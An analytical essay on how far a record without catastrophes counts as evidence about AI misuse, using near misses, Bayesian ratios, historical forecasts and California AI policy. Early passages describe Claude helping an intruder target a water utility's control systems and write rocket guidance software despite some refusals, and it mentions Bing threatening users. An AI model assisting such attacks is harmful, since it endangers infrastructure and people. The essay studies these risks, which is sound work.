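Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, have identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The centre's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. It opens with the case of a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

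Intent is much clearer in cases like these than in the ChatGPT requests, though an arrest doesn't prove guilt. There is still no obvious figure to compare the number with. As chatbots become ordinary tools, more plotters will use them even if doing so doesn't help, just as nearly all recent plotters have used mobile phones. To learn whether AI helps plotters, researchers would need to know whether plots that used it got further than similar plots that didn't.

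The best-documented failure took place in Mexico, where an unidentified attacker broke into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One was a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area, which was broken into in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The security company Gambit found a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, analysed those about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* calls the case an early real-world observation of an adversary using commercial AI to identify and target the systems that run physical equipment.

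The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and GPT models to analyse stolen data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026). The attacker had already compromised the office network and seems not to have planned to attack the water system itself, but Claude identified a connected industrial gateway as a potentially critical target. Claude then compiled lists of likely passwords, but the attempt to get into the control systems failed.

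WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the AI invented no new techniques for attacking industrial systems, and that Dragos found no sign that the utility's industrial systems had been compromised. The AI made the attackers faster and suggested where to look. The commercial models' safeguards evidently did not stop the intrusion, so the utility's own defences (or luck) seem to have protected the industrial systems. OpenAI says it has since banned the accounts involved.

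Anthropic describes a comparable failure with conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since the group came back within hours to ask why. Claude had refused many of the group's requests, but not all.

### Counting near misses

Nuclear engineers have a method for learning from events like the one in Monterrey. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting, so since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied precursors, smaller events that involved some of the steps that lead to reactor core damage. For each event, analysts identify which protections failed and which worked, then calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and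 as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening but closed off the leak after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so there was no serious damage. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. That reactor was at nearly full power, the operators took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half the core melted. Someone counting only meltdowns would have overlooked the Davis-Besse incident and so had no warning of the accident at Three Mile Island.

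If a period of $T$ years contains $k$ precursors, and $p_i$ is the chance that precursor $i$ would have become a catastrophe, a simple estimate of the yearly rate of catastrophes is

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k}{T}.$$

Suppose that investigators knew of thirty intrusions like the one in Monterrey over eighteen months, and that each had a probability $p$ of cutting off a city's water. If $p$ were 1%, we would expect 0.2 such attacks a year, and if it were 0.1%, we would expect 0.02. People who disagree about the risk can then focus on $p$, which engineers can investigate by having attackers target a replica of a control system. Engineers can also recalculate $p$ with one safeguard removed, which can't be inferred from the absence of past catastrophes.

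This also keeps large numbers of trivial attempts from seeming more alarming than they should. If 500 people asked a chatbot about biological weapons, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of going on to cause a catastrophe, together they would contribute 0.005 expected catastrophes. But for biology these chances are guesses, so the totals calculated from them are no more reliable.

The lack of serious attempts can be good evidence for a sceptic. If one biological attack in twenty succeeds, the high rate of 0.2 successful attacks a year implies 4 attempts a year, and the low rate implies 0.4. Even if only a fifth of attempts became known, finding none in eighteen months would be about 2.9 times as likely under the low rate as under the high rate, compared with 1.31 times for the absence of successes alone. None of the biological cases above is a confirmed attempt at an attack, but some are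 unsettled, so the true count may not be zero. The ratio of 2.9 also depends on people agreeing beforehand on what counts as an attempt and how often attempts succeed.

Near misses can give people a false sense of safety. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damaged seals after several of the 24 earlier shuttle flights. Because every shuttle had returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, although the designers had never intended the gas to reach the seals.

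The shuttle's record was far too short to justify that confidence. Twenty-four flights without a disaster are only enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers tended to put it closer to 1 in 100.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the seals. The people discussing the risk looked only at flights that had damaged seals. One of those flights had launched in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. Including the undamaged flights would have shown a clear pattern. All four flights launched at 17°C or below had seal damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. On the morning of the launch it was about 2°C.

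People can make the same mistake with blocked AI attacks by assuming that whatever stopped the last one will stop the next. At Monterrey, the control systems withstood one attacker who used early-2026 models and a list of likely passwords. That is little evidence that a utility still using its equipment's default password is safe.

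## When a clean record is strong evidence

A clean record can settle an argument. The astronomer Martin Rees points out in his 2021 article with Steven Pinker, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, that more than 300 million Americans ate genetically modified crops for two decades without harm. Anyone who had predicted that the crops would poison people within days should have given up the idea long ago, because millions of people would have fallen ill and doctors would have noticed. The same record is much weaker evidence against the claim that the crops slightly raise the risk of a common cancer after thirty years.

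A clean record is strong evidence against a claim when:

- the claim implies that many events should have happened by now;
- exposure has lasted longer than the plausible lag;
- people would have noticed the events and traced them to their cause;
- circumstances during the period match those that the conclusion is about.

The number of events a claim implies makes an enormous difference. Suppose someone claimed in mid-2025 that AI would cause two mass-casualty biological attacks a year. If the rival claim is 0.02 a year, eighteen months without an attack favour the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of

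$$e^{(2 - 0.02) \times 1.5} = e^{2.97} \approx 19.$$

A person who started with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of about 5%. Most people would also find a rate of 0.2 a year alarming, but the same eighteen months gave a likelihood ratio of only 1.31 against it.

The other conditions can undo this. Let $L$ be the lag, $d$ the detection probability and $s$ the share of attacks that safeguards stop. The corrections from the earlier sections then combine into

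$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)(1 - s)\,d\,(T - L)}.$$

A one-year lag alone cuts the ratio from 19 to 2.7. If the only correction is that people learn about just half the attacks, the ratio is 4.4. If it is that safeguards stop 80% of attacks, and the question is how dangerous AI would be without them, the ratio is 1.8. All three corrections together cut it to 1.10. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a record that falls far short on one condition is weak evidence however well it meets the others.

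Changed circumstances don't always reduce to a number like $s$. Zhao and colleagues say that new software or a move to another country's roads can change a self-driving car's failure rate. For AI misuse, a new kind of user could be a similar change.

The claim must also be one that events could contradict. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock found that many experts' predictions were too vague to hold them to account. Tetlock therefore tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Four past warnings about AI or biological weapons met this standard to very different degrees.

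### GPT-2 and the missing flood of fake text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in stages and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's August report on the process, states the worry mildly, saying that the models' "flexibility and generative capabilities also raise misuse concerns". It doesn't predict how often misuse would occur or by when. That month, OpenAI (2019) also said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might lead it not to release the largest one.

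Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics reacted mostly negatively to the decision to keep GPT-2 private. Critics said the model was nothing special and saw no good reason to withhold it.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of either. It also admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

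This was a weak test. The record covered nine months, and for most of that time the public had only the smaller versions. It included no public use of the largest model. Detection was also poor. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but if it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a thousand came from GPT-2, about 98% of the flagged posts would be written by humans.

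As a rough estimate, there was a 60% chance of seeing no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 if GPT-2 was a serious danger, and a 95% chance if it wasn't. Someone who began at 50% that it was dangerous should have gone down to about 39%. The following years were more informative because anyone could download the full model. If the chance of seeing no flood of fake text by late 2022 was only 20% for a dangerous GPT-2 and 90% for a harmless one, the same person starting again from 50% would end at about 18%.

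But OpenAI had given a reason for caution, and it is unfair to judge that as a confident forecast. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares such warnings to those of a doctor whose patient insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns against 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and the patient is fine every time. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. A warning that a dose might be dangerous isn't wrong just because the dose turns out to be safe.

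In a case like this, the next step can become riskier as the clean record grows. Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 mg. Before the patient takes anything, the chance that it lies between 500 and 750 mg is 25%. If the patient takes 500 mg safely, that chance rises to 50%, because the lethal dose must then be above 500 mg.

The comparison assumes that danger rises with every dose. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI still wasn't dangerous by 2500. A sceptic can accept this and reply that defences improve too, so the remaining risk needn't grow with every new model.

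The GPT-2 case supports Alexander better on another point: the lack of harm from GPT-2 was real evidence about that model, but almost none about the models that followed. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that misuse would become more likely if text generators became more reliable and coherent. They have since become both, and hackers and spies now use them.

### A weapon of mass destruction by 2013

The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism published *World at Risk* in December 2008. Congress had ordered the study, and former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led it. In its first sentence, the report said it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commission thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

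This forecast had a deadline and a rough probability, but its threshold was very unclear. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said the forecast depended on a government estimate that could count a single letter bomb that killed one person or a few. Graham pointed out that the anthrax letters killed only five people but cost billions of dollars. Most people who read the headlines probably imagined an attack much worse than a letter.

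No mass-casualty attack of the kind people feared had happened by the end of 2013. In April of that year, someone mailed President Obama and a senator letters containing ricin, a toxin covered by the biological weapons treaty, but nobody fell ill. So the commission was right under the loosest reading but wrong under the one that made the news.

On the stricter reading, if the commission meant a 50% chance of an attack, the chance of no attack was also 50%. At the historical rate of one fatal biological attack in forty years, the chance of none in five years was about 88%, or 1.76 times as high. Someone who began with even odds between the two estimates should therefore have ended with 36% confidence in the commission's. If "more likely than not" meant 70%, the ratio is 2.9 and that confidence falls to 25%. These are noticeable changes, but the historical rate was better founded to begin with,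 and someone who already trusted it had little to learn from the five years.

We can learn slightly more about the commission from the failure. Within days, the Cato Institute complained that the report, at more than 100 pages, did not try to explain where "more likely than not" came from. Without that explanation, nobody could work out afterwards which step had gone wrong. Thirteen months later, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) described the forecast as unanimous, even though Sokolski had criticised it in public.

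One miss on a 50% forecast is weak evidence of bad judgement, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses half of such forecasts. Ten independent misses in a row would be strong evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all ten. Alexander makes the same point with a pundit who says at every election that the winners will become dictators. If someone starts by giving equal weight to the pundit's 90% estimate and their own tiny one, their combined estimate should drop from 45% to about 0.09% after three terms without a dictatorship. If the pundit had said 2%, those three terms would hardly change the estimate.

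Warnings sometimes prevent what they predict. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) gives the examples of acid rain and the ozone layer, where frightening forecasts and growing evidence of damage led countries to cut pollution. In those cases, people can point to the treaties and measure the pollutants. It would be hard to argue that the commission's warning also worked, by leading the world to act decisively and with great urgency, because the commission's own report card in January 2010 gave the US government an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack.

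### Rees against Pinker

Martin Rees's forecast was much more precise. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause "one million casualties in a single event" within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Rees first wrote about these dangers in 2002. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. The Long Now Foundation, which hosts such wagers, lists it as Long Bet #9.

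Then Covid-19 killed millions of people. Natural pandemics didn't count, so the result of the bet depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. But Rees and Pinker agreed to wait, because neither thought anyone could rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

They eventually adopted a criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if two of eleven listed public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who believes that Rees was right about Covid, expected none of the agencies to take a position. One was Chinese, and another, Public Health England, no longer existed. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) admits that the original bet was too vague to settle and that winning it wouldn't resolve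 the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he would probably win, but that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6.

The formal result is almost useless as evidence. The chance that the agencies would not report a leak in time was perhaps 90% if the virus did leak from a laboratory, and perhaps 99% if it came from an animal. Their silence is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the virus came from an animal as if it leaked.

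How a reader should judge Rees's forecast now depends on how likely they think it is that Covid came from a laboratory leak. Suppose they started with even odds between two hypotheses, one giving a 50% chance of such an event in the period, as an even-money bet suggests, and the other giving 5%. The probability of the first hypothesis rises to 91% if the event happened and falls to 34% if it didn't. A reader who shares Pinker's 0.6 for a leak should average the two with those weights and get 68%, which leaves them more worried than before, even though Pinker expected to win the bet. A reader who puts the leak at 10% should end at 40%, and one who puts it at 27.5% should stay at 50%.

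Deliberate attacks are simpler to judge, because no known attack came close to a million casualties. But Rees didn't say how he divided the risk between terrorism and accidents. If he put the chance of such an attack at 25% over the four years, the absence of one is only 1.33 times as likely under a rival estimate of near zero as under his. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give Rees's a 43% chance.

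Rees's reason for his forecast can be right even if the forecast fails. He wrote that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions – of people" able to cause a biological disaster. Righetti's estimate that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without AI help would make that roughly correct. In that case, Rees overestimated how many of them would try or how often they would make a mistake. Pinker's case on the betting site rested partly on how few would try. He argued that very few people want senseless destruction and that even fewer have the skill and discipline for it. He also argued that the odds are against any extreme and specific type of event that has never happened. That is a sound starting point, but Rees also had a sound reply, which was that when rare extremes do most of the harm, many good years can come before a bad one that outweighs them all.

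### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

On 26 June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess". Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'* reports that he blamed social media companies for failing to protect people from false AI-generated content. The next day, Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* quoted his prediction that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press.

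Other forecasts were harder to get wrong. In August 2024 the digital forensics expert Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", but that nobody knew how much (Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). This forecast didn't specify a minimum effect, so a single fake phone call would have been enough to make it true.

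In January 2024 up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The call was memorable partly because nobody repeated it. PolitiFact also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said that AI hadn't driven two of the main false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

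The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examines all the cases from elections around the world in a database kept by WIRED magazine. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive voters. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most for each of the other 39. In the United States, crude fakes made without AI, such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, turned up seven times as often as AI-generated content.

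This record does well on nearly every condition. About 60 countries held national elections that year, so there were many chances for disruption. The magician needed only 20 minutes, which suggests that the lag was short. Large-scale deception is fairly visible because it has to reach many people, though fakes in private chat groups are easy to miss and the database is surely incomplete.

Suppose Schmidt's view implied serious disruption in one election in ten, and the sceptical view implied one in a hundred. If deepfakes seriously disrupted none of the 60 elections, the likelihood ratio in favour of the sceptics is $(0.99/0.9)^{60}$, or about 300. The elections shared the same tools and social media platforms, so they were not 60 independent trials. If they provided only as much evidence as 20 independent trials, the ratio is 6.7, which still lowers the probability of Schmidt's view from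 50% to 13%.

Romania might be an exception. Its constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 over an online influence campaign. The ruling mentioned AI but was mostly about coordinated TikTok accounts. Counting Romania as one disrupted election in 60 would lower the ratio from 300 to about 28. With either ratio, a fair reader should move a long way towards the sceptics' view.

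The sceptics also deserve credit for their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan argued before 2024 that the hard part of an influence campaign is getting people to see and believe a message, and that AI mainly makes messages cheaper to produce. Schmidt knows a lot about technology, but his forecast was mostly about voters. Its failure is a good reason to trust him less on elections, but a much weaker reason to distrust biologists who warn about pathogens.

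The 2024 count may already be out of date. The American Prospect (April 2026) described American politics as inundated with deepfakes and quoted Sarah Kreps of Cornell University as saying that new laws would address "yesterday's problems". More deepfakes don't necessarily mean more deceived voters, and the sceptics' explanation still applies if persuasion is still difficult. But that is a reason to trust the explanation rather than the clean record of 2024, which covers only the tools available that year.

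### The decades without nuclear war

Nuclear war is first on Palladium's list of apocalypses that never happened. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since August 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the roughly 77 years since. The weapons have been ready for use for almost all of that time, and nobody would have overlooked a nuclear war.

By the rule of three, this record of 77 quiet years puts an upper bound of about 3.9% a year on the risk. That is good evidence against the view that war was nearly inevitable. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, for instance, said in 1960 that without arms control some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. But if the risk were 1% a year, which few people would call safe, there would still have been a 46% chance of 77 quiet years.

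The years were also far from independent. Most of the danger probably came from a small number of crises, and the same few governments and policies shaped all of them. If there were ten serious crises and none led to nuclear war, the 95% upper limit on the chance of war per crisis is 26%.

There were also near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and some accounts credit another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, with stopping him. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm. The public learned about both incidents only years later, so a record that includes every war can still leave out near misses.

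The precursor method from reactor safety gives a rough estimate of the risk from such incidents. If three of them each had a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected number of wars over 77 years is 0.3, or about 0.4% a year. If each chance was one in a hundred, the figure is about 0.04% a year. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war would be likely at either rate, so people who disagree about the risk have to argue about how likely each incident was to lead to war.

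### Records that only survivors can read

Disasters that would kill everyone pose a further problem, because nobody would be left to record one. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. They disagree about how much it should change a survivor's estimate of the risk, since surviving a dangerous period is surely some evidence that it was less dangerous than it might have been.

The disagreement hardly matters for AI misuse. Suppose there was a 50% chance of an attack that would have killed 10 million people, about 0.12% of humanity. Even if we correct fully for the missing observers, a randomly chosen survivor would have had a 49.97% chance of living in a world where the attack took place. If the attack would have killed 90% of humanity instead, that chance would be about 9%. Missing observers therefore distort the record badly only when a disaster kills a large share of the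 people who could have recorded it.

Setting a deadline and waiting is also a poor way to test forecasts of extinction, as Harford notes. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. If the right figure were 5%, there would still be a 95% chance of no such loss by then, so its absence would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Losses of a thousand lives could provide an earlier test, but they are informative about larger losses only if both have similar causes. For example, a run of shootings or bombings would not show whether someone could start an epidemic.

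### Claims about AI misuse

The same test gives very different results for different claims about AI. "Anyone can now make a bioweapon" is the easiest to reject if we take it literally. In Righetti's model, biologists make 0.3 attempts per million people a year. Suppose a billion chatbot users had been able to make a bioweapon since mid-2025 and tried at a hundredth of that rate. They would make about three attempts a year. If nearly all of these succeeded, as the word "anyone" suggests, the chance of eighteen months without an attack would be about 1%.

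People who say this often mean something weaker, such as that a chatbot can help a determined person past one obstacle. A clean record is weaker evidence against that claim.

The table below gives the approximate likelihood ratio against each claim in early December 2026. The biological rows use eighteen months of exposure and assume no lag unless noted. The NotPetya row uses fifteen months, starting from the first campaign in which AI reportedly did most of the hacking, and compares the claim with a rate of one such attack in ten years. The table omits claims that criminals can use AI to break into organisations because that record isn't clean.

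| Claim | Ratio against it | How strongly the record counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can now make a bioweapon | 87 | Very strongly, if "now" means since mid-2025 |
| AI causes two mass-casualty biological attacks a year | 19 | Strongly, but the ratio is only 2.7 if attackers needed a year to prepare |
| AI has raised the rate of cyberattacks on the scale of NotPetya to two a year | 11 | Fairly strongly, since attackers adopt hacking tools within months |
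| AI has made fatal biological attacks ten times as common | 1.4 | Weakly |
| Hackers using AI have hidden access to power or water systems | 1.03 | Hardly at all, because most such access would still be secret |
| A model released this autumn makes biological attacks much easier | 1 | Not at all, because attackers have had no time to use it |
| AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months (Amodei's warning of September 2026, from Homeland Security News Wire) | About 1 | Not yet, because the period runs until September 2027 |
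| The yearly chance of an epidemic has risen by a percentage point | 1.015 | Hardly at all |

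## What the record should change in a policy decision

If a government becomes convinced that catastrophic misuse is less likely than it had thought, it still has to decide whether to act, for example by making DNA suppliers screen their customers. That decision also depends on how much harm an attack would do, how many attacks the measure would prevent, what the measure would cost and whether the government could adopt it later.

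Let $r$ be the expected number of attacks a year without the measure, $H$ the harm from each attack, $f$ the share of attacks that the measure prevents, and $C$ its yearly cost. On average, the measure saves more than it costs if

$$f\,r\,H > C, \quad\text{or}\quad r > \frac{C}{fH}.$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even rate. A clean record can lower $r$, but it does nothing to the break-even rate.

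In the baseline example, someone considered rates of 0.2 and 0.02 attacks a year equally likely, so their expected rate was 0.11. After eighteen quiet months, it is about 0.098. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of harm, including whatever value the government places on lives, and a measure would prevent one attack in ten. The measure was worth up to $1.1 billion a year before the quiet period and is worth up to $980 million now. If it costs $1 billion a year, it was slightly worthwhile before and is slightly wasteful now. The quiet period doesn't change the decision if the measure costs $100 million, which is still well below its value, or $5 billion, which was always too expensive.

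The other numbers in the decision are usually uncertain by much more than the quiet period changes the expected rate. The quiet period lowered that rate by only 11%, whereas Righetti's range for the deaths in a lone-wolf epidemic spans a factor of 100. Starting beliefs also matter more than the quiet period. The most someone should now pay for the measure is about $340 million a year if they initially gave the high rate a 10% probability, and $1.77 billion if they gave it 90%.

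A clean record should change policy much more when it is strong evidence. Someone who thought in mid-2025 that the rate was equally likely to be two attacks a year or 0.02 expected about one a year, and should now expect about 0.12. By their estimate, the measure's value has fallen from about $10 billion a year to $1.2 billion. A government that adopted a $5 billion version because it held that earlier belief should now drop it.

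### Waiting for another clean year

A cautious official may prefer to wait a year for more evidence. In the baseline example, one more clean year favors the low rate by a likelihood ratio of $e^{0.18}$, or about 1.20. The probability of the high rate falls from 43% to 39%, and the expected rate falls from 0.098 to 0.090. To get this small update, the official accepts about a 9% chance of an attack during the year. An attack would raise the probability of the high rate to 87%, but it would also do $100 billion of harm.

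Waiting for information is worthwhile only if the information could change the decision. No number of clean years would change the decision to fund the $100 million measure for someone choosing between these two rates, because the measure saves $200 million a year even at the low rate. A year's delay gives up an expected net benefit of $880 million.

The case for waiting is stronger if the measure costs $950 million. The measure is worth $980 million now, so a year's delay loses only about $30 million on average. After another year without a catastrophe, it would be worth about $900 million, less than its cost, and a government that had adopted it would want to repeal it. Waiting is probably better if repeal is nearly impossible, but if repeal is easy, the government can adopt the measure now and drop it later.

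Some effects of delay can't be undone either. A rule that developers must test a model before publishing its parameters doesn't help with a model whose parameters are already public. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. If a country in the baseline example began drafting a law only after its first attack, and the law took effect two years later, the chance of a second attack in the meantime would be about 29%.

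Experiments can also provide evidence faster than waiting. The Active Site trial gave a ratio of about 2.4 against AI having doubled novices' odds of success in the laboratory. The trial did not measure the yearly rate of attacks, but in the baseline example, reaching a ratio that large would take nearly five years without an attack.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues don't say which mistake is worse, because their report makes no policy recommendations. But they warn that a model may be dangerous even if testers find no dangers in it, especially if the testers had little time or access.

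This dilemma became a practical question in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from large AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it. They objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, in a letter quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Their objection is close to the argument from a clean record. The publication Transformer reported a sudden rise around the same time in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from critics of the bill who doubted that AI could ever pose catastrophic risks.

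Casper and colleagues think demanding too much evidence favours inaction, partly because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Unprecedented harms also leave no data until they happen. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more research to delay regulation.

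The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", but large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer. Evidence that AI has contributed to mass deaths really is lacking, so people who ask for more of it may have a good point, whatever their motives.

Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen aims for process rules, including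 registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

They also answer two objections. One is that these duties would burden developers, and they reply that the leading companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. The other is that process rules would lead to stricter rules, which they say would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Both replies are reasonable, but a process rule still has to pass the break-even test. It may prevent few attacks directly, so most of its value depends on somebody reading the information it produces, such as incident reports, and acting differently as a result.

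*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) reaches a similar position. Newsom requested the report, which takes no side on any particular bill. It recommends "evidence-generating" policies such as public disclosure by AI companies, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. It also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, which is much the same as uplift.

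Bommasani and colleagues accept evidence of risk other than past harm. They point out that we can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. Between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the evidence of a risk from weapons had grown, although nobody had carried out an attack.

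### The case against acting early

Governments have overreacted to threats before. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and that autumn the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, for every 100,000 people who received it, and the government stopped the programme in December. It could have stockpiled the vaccine and started vaccinating people only if the virus appeared elsewhere. That would have kept most of the protection while avoiding unnecessary vaccinations, which nobody could undo.

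The economist Tyler Cowen makes a broader case for going ahead with AI. Nobody could foresee what fire or the printing press would lead to, he argues, and people were still right to use them. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes this and objects that "we can't predict anything" doesn't imply "it will be fine". In early 2020, it recalls, some doctors found no study of whether the new coronavirus spread between people, announced that there was no evidence that it did, and resisted precautions. The objection is right about the logic. But Cowen's examples are a fair reminder that the cost of a restriction includes benefits that nobody can yet name. (He was discussing human extinction, though the point about costs applies to misuse as well.)

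Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have set up a state board to oversee large AI models and required their developers, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt certain safeguards. Casper and colleagues list him among those who opposed the bill because it addressed harms nobody had observed. His position in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) is more mixed. He agrees that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagrees with people who see no problem to solve.

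His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, so a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous and escape the rules, while the public felt safer than it was. In the break-even formula's terms, he thought $f$ was lower than the bill's supporters assumed. He also thought $C$ was too high, because the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, likewise said that the bill would have stifled innovation. Such costs are hard to check, because the products that a law prevented are no easier to count than the attacks it prevented.

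Newsom also wanted rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Researchers can do this analysis without waiting for an attack, for example by tracking how models perform on hacking tests. But he didn't say what result would justify a law like SB 1047, so nobody could tell when the evidence had met his standard.

A year after the veto, he signed a different law, SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.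 Brookings describes this approach as building the evidence for later regulation, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues wanted.

Much of that evidence will stay out of public view. Large developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the law exempts the reports from California's public records act. State officials could therefore learn of several serious incidents while none appeared in the public record.

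In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as an attempt to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. From 2029, only registered auditors may check AI systems for compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires companies to be audited, though an audit may reduce a company's liability. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing independent auditors inside AI companies.

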